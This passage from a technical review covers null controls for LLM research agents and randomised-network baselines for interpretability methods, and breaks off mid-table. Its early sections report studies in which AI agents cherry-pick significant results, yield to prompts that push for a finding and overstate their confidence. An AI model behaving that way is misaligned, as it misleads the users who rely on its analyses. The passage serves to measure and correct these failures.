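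A user may also want to ignore effects too small to matter. A school paying for more teachers needs an improvement large enough to justify the cost. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore tried a null in which the signal explained 1 per cent of the variance. The football and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent now answered yes on average to the null as well. Even an effect this small can be statistically significant in a large table.

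They also compared the agent with 29 human teams that had earlier analysed the football data independently. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the same 0 to 100 scale. Seventy-six per cent of the human reports scored above 50, compared with 86 per cent of the agent's runs, but with only 29 reports, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent's answers clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly. This comparison can't show who makes more false positives, since no human team analysed shuffled data.

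### When the agent decides what counts as evidence

The agents in the checks above were told to base their answers on statistical significance. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, November 2026) let each agent choose its own standard of evidence. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors with anonymous names. It had to either build a model that it believed would forecast later returns better than their historical average or conclude that no model would.

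In 110 samples, none of the predictors had any connection with returns. GPT-6.1 Sol still reported a successful forecast in 16 per cent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34 per cent, Qwen3-32B in 35 per cent and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44 per cent. A formal regression test with a correction for multiple comparisons gave a false positive in 8 per cent of the same samples. The agents weren't breaking an instruction, because no significance level had been requested, so their rates show how little evidence they required by default.

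All four agents still had fewer false positives than a careless analyst who reported every predictor that was significant at the 5 per cent level before any correction. That analyst would have reported at least one false positive in 51 per cent of the 80 null samples from the main design, whereas the agents' false-positive rates in those samples were between 16 and 42 per cent.

A low threshold also helps an agent find real signals. When one predictor explained 1 per cent of the variance in returns, Terra reported success in 84 per cent of samples and the formal test in 56 per cent. For a fair comparison, Liu loosened the formal test until its false positive rate matched each agent's. None of the three commercial agents was then clearly better or worse than the test, but Qwen3-32B was worse by 26 to 42 percentage points, depending on the matching method.

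Liu then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to report success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 per cent level, taking into account everything it had tried. Liu also reran the original task with Sol and Terra, in case their providers had changed the models in the meantime.

| Agent | False positives, original prompt | False positives, 5% rule | Detections, original prompt | Detections, 5% rule |
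|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The false positives almost disappeared, but so did most of the detections by Sol and Terra. A formal test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have detected about 25 per cent of the signals, so these two agents became more cautious than the rule required. Opus lost far fewer detections, and under the rule it still found slightly more signals than the 39 per cent or so that an equally strict formal test would have found.

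### Repeated searches of the same data

Naming a significance level in the prompt doesn't always prevent false positives. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven models, including Qwen3.5-9B and several Gemma 4 models, randomised experiments with no treatment effect. The outcomes were real records, such as users' ratings on a beer website. A virtual coin toss assigned each user to "treatment" or "control", and nothing else differed between the groups. The researchers told each model in the prompt that a product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the effect was significant at p < 0.05.

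The model could reduce the noise by predicting each outcome from the user's history. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a set of features, such as the number of ratings in the previous 90 days, and saw the resulting estimate and p-value. It then chose which analysis to report. Across 240 experiments per model, 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of the reported results were false positives.

Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive 40 per cent of the time. The real rate was much lower because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and differed only in how they adjusted for history. But the choice still invalidates the reported p-value, as the formula for the estimate shows. For each user $i$ it combines two predictions, $\hat\mu_1$ for the outcome with the treatment and $\hat\mu_0$ for the outcome without it, with a correction for their errors:

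$$\psi_i = \hat\mu_1(x_i) - \hat\mu_0(x_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1(x_i))}{e} - \frac{(1-A_i)\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(x_i))}{1-e}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the user's history, $Y_i$ is the observed outcome, $A_i$ is 1 for treated users and 0 for the rest, and $e = 1/2$ is the probability of treatment. The estimated effect is the average of $\psi_i$. If the predictions are fixed before the treatment assignments are revealed, their errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. But a model that chooses the predictions after seeing the estimates can choose those whose errors happened to favour an effect.

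The researchers' remedy is to reveal the experiment in batches.

1. The model proposes an analysis for the next batch.
2. The system locks this analysis, then reveals the batch and applies the analysis to it.
3. The model sees the result and may change the analysis, but only for later batches.
4. The final estimate combines all the batches, each with the analysis locked for it.

This reduced false positives to between 5.4 and 7.9 per cent, with an average of 6.8 per cent across all the models. The average was 11.1 per cent when the models searched the complete data and 7.5 per cent for their first analyses, made before they saw any outcome, so searching added about 3.6 percentage points. The first analyses should have given 5 per cent. If the eleven models shared the same 240 random assignments, as the design suggests, this means about 18 false positives instead of the expected 12, a difference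 that could be chance.

The benefit came from fixing each analysis before seeing the data it was tested on. When He and colleagues applied all the analyses from the batch experiments to the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8 and 12.1 per cent. An analyst of agent logs could likewise keep improving a prompt, as long as they count each log's result only under the prompt that was fixed before anyone opened that log.

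### Causes of false findings

Some false findings come from misreading statistics. In one run on the shuffled data about affairs, GPT-5.2-Codex found that 25.7 per cent of people without children and 24.7 per cent of people with children had had an affair. The p-values were 0.78 and 0.87, so the data gave no evidence of a difference. The agent nevertheless concluded that having children was associated with fewer affairs and answered 80 out of 100. Because the statistics were correct and the error was only in the conclusion, a second program that compares each conclusion with its p-values could catch it.

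More often, an agent runs several sound tests and relies on the most significant result. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, GPT-5.2-Codex found no significant effect of age (p = 0.31) or help (p = 0.14), but found a significant effect of sex (p = 0.012). It called this a weak yes and answered 60. The error was more likely because the question named three variables, and three independent tests at the 5 per cent level give at least one false positive 14 per cent of the time. The agent also mentioned another model of the same data in which nothing was significant.

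Language models can report patterns that come from their background knowledge rather than the data. When Ishikawa and colleagues asked for rules behind number series, o3 and o4-mini offered explanations based on atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes. Column names could have a similar effect in a table. If an agent reported a link between "smoking" and "lung disease" in 12 of 40 shuffled tables, but in only 4 of 40 when the same columns were called `feature1` and `feature2` (invented figures), the difference would be due to the names. None of the studies here reports this comparison for shuffled data alone, so the size of the effect is unknown. Liu guarded against it by hiding the predictors' names and rescaling the numbers, and found that Opus 5.5 could recall some historical investment returns without any tools.

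Pressure to produce a finding has the largest effect in these studies. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data where every true effect was zero. The agents reported a significant result 54 to 98 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the most cautious of Liu's four agents, reported a significant result 88 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, so the prompt may not explain the whole contrast, but a model's false positive rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another.

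Less direct pressure also affects what models report. Liu added a sentence saying either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to succeed. Across 160 samples, some of which did contain a signal, Opus 5.5 reported success in 61 per cent with the optimistic sentence and 32 per cent with the pessimistic one. For Terra the figures were 87 and 34 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex's answers varied much less in the study by Rewolinski and colleagues, where the five changes, including the two leading statements, explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in answers to any question. They instructed the agent to judge by statistical significance, which may have made it less susceptible to these changes.

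*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) summarises an experiment in which two coding agents analysed four political science datasets with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct, but searched systematically through many analyses when the prompt described this as reporting uncertainty. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks where the right answer was that the data or code was missing. When the prompt pushed for confirmation, accuracy on these tasks fell from 100 to 70 per cent for Claude Code and from 90 to 60 per cent for Codex. Accuracy across all tasks did not fall, so that figure alone would have hidden the problem.

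The user's wishes can determine the result on real data too. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded with defensible methods (p = 0.0006 and p = 0.855). They propose that agents should instead try to refute claims.

### Correcting for the agent's search

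Agents often try to correct their own results for multiple tests, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't restore valid p-values, because the agent decides which tests to count after it has seen the data. In an invented example, an agent looks over 30 relationships, tests the three that seem most promising, and divides its significance threshold by three when it should divide by 30.

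Unlike a human analyst, an agent can be restarted with no memory of what it has seen. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the results.

1. Save the code of the analysis $q$ that the agent reported, along with its p-value, $p$.
2. Draw many subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each. Mark the subsamples where the result looks at least as favourable as the original.
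3. Reset the agent, let it analyse the subsamples from the beginning, and record how often it chooses $q$ again.
4. Divide how often it chooses $q$ on the favourable subsamples by how often it chooses $q$ overall. This ratio is the selection multiplier, $\lambda$.

If there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of $p$ or less with probability $p$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of such a result among the cases where the agent chooses $q$:

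$$\Pr(P \le p \mid \text{chooses } q) = \frac{\Pr(\text{chooses } q \mid P \le p)}{\Pr(\text{chooses } q)}\;p = \lambda p.$$

So the corrected p-value is the original one multiplied by $\lambda$. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Multiplying by 2.42 would turn a reported p-value of 0.03 (an invented figure) into 0.073. In data on the minimum wage, $\lambda$ was nearly 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so its p-value needed no correction.

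In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5 per cent. It requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing stabilises as the dataset grows. It can't correct for a person who keeps rewriting the prompt until the agent finds something.

An ordinary Monte Carlo test is simpler if a good null is available, as long as each null run repeats the agent's whole search, not just its final code. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about negative controls in general.

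### Stated confidence

Asking the agent how sure it is would take much less computation. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this approach by having a second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex review each finished analysis, including its code, and estimate how many of 100 reasonable repetitions would give a more positive answer. They compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that did give a more positive answer.

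The rank correlation between the estimates and the actual values was 0.34 on the real datasets and 0.18 on shuffled data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the analyses in the right order, and 0 that they were unrelated to it. The estimates were therefore less informative on shuffled data, where a warning was most needed. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whether the answer was typical or extreme.

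Liu asked the agents for the probability that their forecasting model would beat the historical average. In the main experiments, the three commercial agents reported success if and only if they gave a probability of at least 50 per cent, so the probability mostly duplicated the verdict. Using both hardly improved predictions of which forecasting models would succeed, compared with using the verdict alone.

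The probabilities were also too high. After a positive verdict, Opus 5.5 gave its model an average 59 per cent chance of beating the historical average over the next 360 months, but only 41 per cent of these models did. The figures were 69 and 48 per cent for Sol, and 66 and 35 per cent for Terra. Qwen3-32B gave the lowest average probability, 54 per cent, but only 8 per cent of its models succeeded, counting runs without a usable forecast as failures.

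## Randomised networks as baselines for interpretability methods

A randomised network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights. Applying an interpretability method to both networks shows how much its results depend on training. Researchers have tried this with most of the popular methods, and the random network often scores nearly as well as the trained one. How to interpret similar scores depends on what the method was supposed to show.

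### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which for a photo of a bird measures how much the "bird" score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps often outline the bird, which makes them look convincing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several such methods by randomising a classifier's layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. On Inception v3, an image classifier, the gradient map changed as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same picture even after every layer was random. Its map of a bird also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network,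 because the method was picking up the bird's edges.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input, and for these the result depends on how the maps are compared. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map consists of $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, so it is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore always be digit-shaped. After randomisation, these maps still resembled the originals when Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values, but the correlation fell to about zero when they kept the signs.

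The test has problems of its own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes it. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of corresponding patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned random pixels would appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.

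Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Suppose the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing above it can, so an accurate map should leave that pixel blank whether or not $g$ is random. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of the classifier VGG-16, features such as grass and the surface of a lake correctly stayed irrelevant. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't justify maps that stay the same after every layer is randomised.

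The choice of images also affects the result. When a photograph contains one object, any map that outlines the object looks right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with several objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, where one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed these tests. Their maps highlighted the object that the network had learned to name, and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the weights to some extent, although an image of a single object would not show this.

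### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task with little help from the network it is meant to test. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the network unchanged and replaces the task to measure how much a probe can memorise.

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a random label from those of the real task, keeping the labels about as common as they really are.
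2. Give every occurrence of the word this label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

For example, if the real task is to label parts of speech, a random draw might make "run" an adjective and "garden" a preposition. "Run" would then count as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run every day". These labels have no basis in English, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its label.

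Hewitt and Liang trained probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3 per cent).

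Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented selectivity as a standard baseline, although it has two known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The real label of "love" depends on the sentence, while its control label never changes, so the best solution to the control task is a lookup table. A probe could be bad at memorising words and still powerful enough to learn rules about context by itself.

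The other weakness is that control accuracy, which was supposed to depend only on the probe, also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the probes received activations from a random model instead of a trained one. A difference in selectivity between two layers could therefore come from the probe or the network. Selectivity also doesn't isolate what training contributed, which requires randomising the network.

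### Three probes tested against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks, each time comparing a trained network with 100 randomised ones.

The first is the sentiment task, in which no layer of BERT-base-uncased significantly beat the random networks, though the gap did widen in later layers. The researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative. Random networks probably do well here because sentiment depends so much on individual words. Suppose each word has its own fixed random vector $e_i$. A probe with weights $w$, applied to the average over $n$ words, computes

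$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot e_i,$$

so every word contributes its own score. Training the probe can make the score of "awful" negative and that of "superb" positive even though the vectors mean nothing. Random layers distort the vectors but needn't destroy this information.

The same network did better on parts of speech. With probes trained on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Most words are usually the same part of speech, so knowing the word is enough to get most of the answers right, and the word's identity survives a pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with random networks rather than with guessing leaves out this contribution and measures only what training added.

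The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them, and randomised only the transformer blocks above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the null.

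That figure probably exaggerates the size of the gain, because 100 networks with the same embeddings are unlikely to differ much. But the gain is real, and it came from the trained layers, since the random networks kept the trained embeddings. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the gain would presumably have been much larger. That comparison would test whether training taught Pythia some geography, but not whether its layers work out where places are, because much of the answer is already in the embeddings.

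### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs are a harder case, because nobody specifies in advance what their features should represent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | How they made it | What remains |
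|---|---|---|
| Trained | Left it unchanged | Everything |
| Randomised with embeddings | Redrew all weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The architecture and the scale of the weights |
| Randomised without embeddings | Did the same, but kept the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back | Also what the network had learned about single tokens |
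| Step 0 | Used the saved weights from before training | The architecture and the original scale |
| Noise control | Kept the trained network, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred | The learned weights, without any consistent input |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then described 100 features from each SAE. Heap and colleagues scored most of the descriptions with fuzzing, in which a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to decide whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

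In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained network and its random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On other common measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, the random networks were also much closer to the trained one than to the noise control. The gap between the trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, where the random versions had relatively low scores.

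The scores may also be insensitive to other faults. One SAE that Heap and colleagues trained on Pythia-1b was far too small, with only twice as many features as the layer has dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than a normal SAE, but its descriptions scored about the same.

The random networks' features are often sensible. One feature from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9b responds to the word "papers", and the model described it that way. Other features received useless descriptions. A feature in a randomised version responds to the token "lat", but the model described it as covering common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts". Another responds to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but the model described it as being about people or entities with authority over something.

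Heap and colleagues expected training to produce more abstract features, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. They added up a feature's activation on each token across its strongest examples. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

shown here in bits. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

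Entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random ones it was generally lower and features didn't become more complex in later layers. The noise control also had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained version of Pythia-6.9b differed because some of its features had both high entropy and good descriptions, so one description correctly covered many different tokens. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and an SAE feature that responds to a single word could still be something the network learned. But comparing each feature's entropy with its description score takes little work and reveals a difference that average scores hide.

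### Why a reading of a random network can be true

Many of these readings are correct, unlike a pipeline's finding of coordination in a scrambled log. The "papers" feature, for example, does respond to "papers". Random weights transform the input without erasing it, so the activations still contain structure from the input that an SAE can find.

Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose a text contains a few of many possible elements, such as words, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero. The input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ assigns a direction to each element and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

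$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few elements are active, so we can use an SAE to look for them as we would in the original input. Real networks aren't linear, but in small simulations a random two-layer network preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results with Pythia.

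A feature description can support at least two claims. The first is that the feature responds to a certain kind of text. The noise control is a reasonable null for this claim, and the descriptions beat it easily. The second is that training created the feature, and the right null for this claim is a random network. A high average score doesn't establish the second claim, which is usually the one people care about, since a simple text search can find a word like "papers".

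Trained networks sometimes beat the random baseline. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In a 2024 study of chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because a useful concept needn't be rare. In language, a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse features of the input already resemble concepts. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, and no single part of the input represents it.

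A random network has an advantage whenever individual tokens give away the answer, so a better test would use properties that don't depend on any one word, such as whether a story's narrator is lying. Before testing the rest of the network, the experimenter could check that a probe on the embeddings alone fails to detect the property.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and fixed part of the SAE at random values to test whether the SAE's own training matters.

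An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines which direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Each of the three baselines restricts either the encoder or the decoder.

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but only as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
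- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine when a feature is active are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In the headline results, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on three tests. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described features and then used the descriptions to predict which passages activate them. The baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, and the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. The editing test measured whether changing features could alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language Parisians speak. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

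These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The table gives results for BatchTopK, one of the SAE designs, with about 160 features active at a time. Each number is an average over three seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
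| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Taking the best of three baselines on each test favours the baselines. Across two designs, three layers and all the frozen variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30. Training an SAE therefore helps, but surprisingly little on the tests that people use to argue that features are meaningful. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained SAE gains 0.22 over guessing and a dictionary of random directions gains 0.19. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept fairly well by luck.

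The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it appears. A description is scored on when the feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so it isn't a null for this claim. The frozen encoder is much closer to a null, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of its directions is below $10^{-315}$. But this only rules out a close match. Take a random starting direction $w_0$ and any feature direction $y$ at right angles to it. The vector

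$$v = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,y$$

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with $y$ is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the typical similarity between random directions is about 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves room for a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened it to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Since the scores fell so little, this freedom can't explain most of the baseline's success.

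The editing test has a different problem, which is that an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged, and such an edit gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, whether or not any part of it was frozen. Probably none of them changed the intended facts very often, so the near-tie at that layer isn't evidence that random features are as good as learned ones.

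Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and reporting the gap separately for each test. The auto-interpretability score still has some use. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina report that it averaged 0.866 for the neurons of a small transformer designed to use only a few neurons at a time, and 0.605 for those of an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

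### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly performs one task by itself. In the greater-than task, for example, a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. To test a proposed circuit, researchers leave the connections inside it alone and replace the values passing through all the others with values from a similar sentence that lacks the crucial information, such as one whose first year is 1901.

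Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it. If the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model should be unrelated to that of the full model. And the circuit shouldn't contain connections that make no difference.

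The last of these tests needs a null distribution, because removing any connection changes the output a little. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections and measure the change in output. Repeating this shows the typical effect of removing a useless connection, and removing a real one should have a larger effect.

| Circuit | Performs like the full model | The rest can't do the task | No useless connections |
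|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits show that a real circuit can pass the tests. A circuit that fails may still reflect real structure, because the tests demand near-perfection, and Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were still very different from random parts of the model. Passing is also limited evidence. Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property being tested, so a circuit passes unless the data give enough evidence against it, and passing gets easier with fewer examples.

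Shi and colleagues also propose more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model. These test whether the researchers found the right part of the network, but not whether the search would have found an equally good circuit in an untrained network. A claim about what training produced therefore needs a randomised network as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

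### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than identifying a circuit. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both matched or both unmatched. An obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether the network does this.

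1. Choose a map that translates the network's activations into a new set of coordinates, and pick the coordinates that should hold one of the algorithm's variables, such as "the first pair matches".
2. Run the network on one input, say cat–cat and dog–pig. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is no.
3. Run it on another input whose first pair doesn't match, and copy the chosen coordinates from this run into the first one.
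4. Translate back into activations and let the network finish. If the coordinates hold the variable, the answer should change to yes, because now neither pair counts as matching.

The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers train the map to maximise this score and usually restrict it to linear functions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without some such restriction the test is uninformative, because under fairly mild assumptions a sufficiently flexible map can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm for the task. If every input produces different activations, the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input from its activations and works out the algorithm's variables itself. A large enough probe can do much the same by memorising the vocabulary.

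Experiments by Sutter and colleagues confirm this. Randomly initialised networks scored over 80 per cent with non-linear maps. Randomly initialised Pythia language models reached 100 per cent on the indirect object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The smallest Pythia models can't do this task even after training, but they found maps that aligned these models with an algorithm for it.

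Requiring a linear map avoids the problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Random networks offer at least a partial solution, because their score shows how much a given kind of map can achieve on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as Pythia's training progressed. An experimenter could therefore start with a linear map, make it more flexible in steps, and report the scores of the trained and random networks at each one. If the trained network reaches a high score with a much simpler map than the random network needs, training has made the algorithm's variables easier to find, even if a more complex map would give both networks 100 per cent.

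## Controls for methods that put a model's activations into words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations and describes them in words. It is far more flexible than a probe or the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, and it can draw on everything it learned in training. It gives users a fluent answer to almost any question about the activations, but they can't tell from the answer whether its content came from the activations or from the verbaliser itself.

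Most verbalisers work in three steps.

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for a second model that contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and insert the recorded activations at the placeholders.
3. Let the second model write its answer.

The second model is usually a copy of the target, so it can process the target's activations with little or no translation. Patchscopes uses the copy without further training and inserts a single activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the copy on activations paired with questions and answers, and inserts the activations of every token. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues train the copy on a wider mix of tasks and call the result an activation oracle.

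Suppose the target reads a text about the United States, and a researcher asks the verbaliser which currency the country uses and gets the answer "the dollar". The target's activations may have contained the dollar, or only the country's name. If they contained only the name, the verbaliser supplied the currency from its own training, and the researcher has learned nothing that wasn't already in the text.

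### Three tests of where an answer comes from

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or from prompting it. They took questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, from earlier evaluations of verbalisers.

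Their first test is a text-only baseline, in which the second model receives the original text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the second model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
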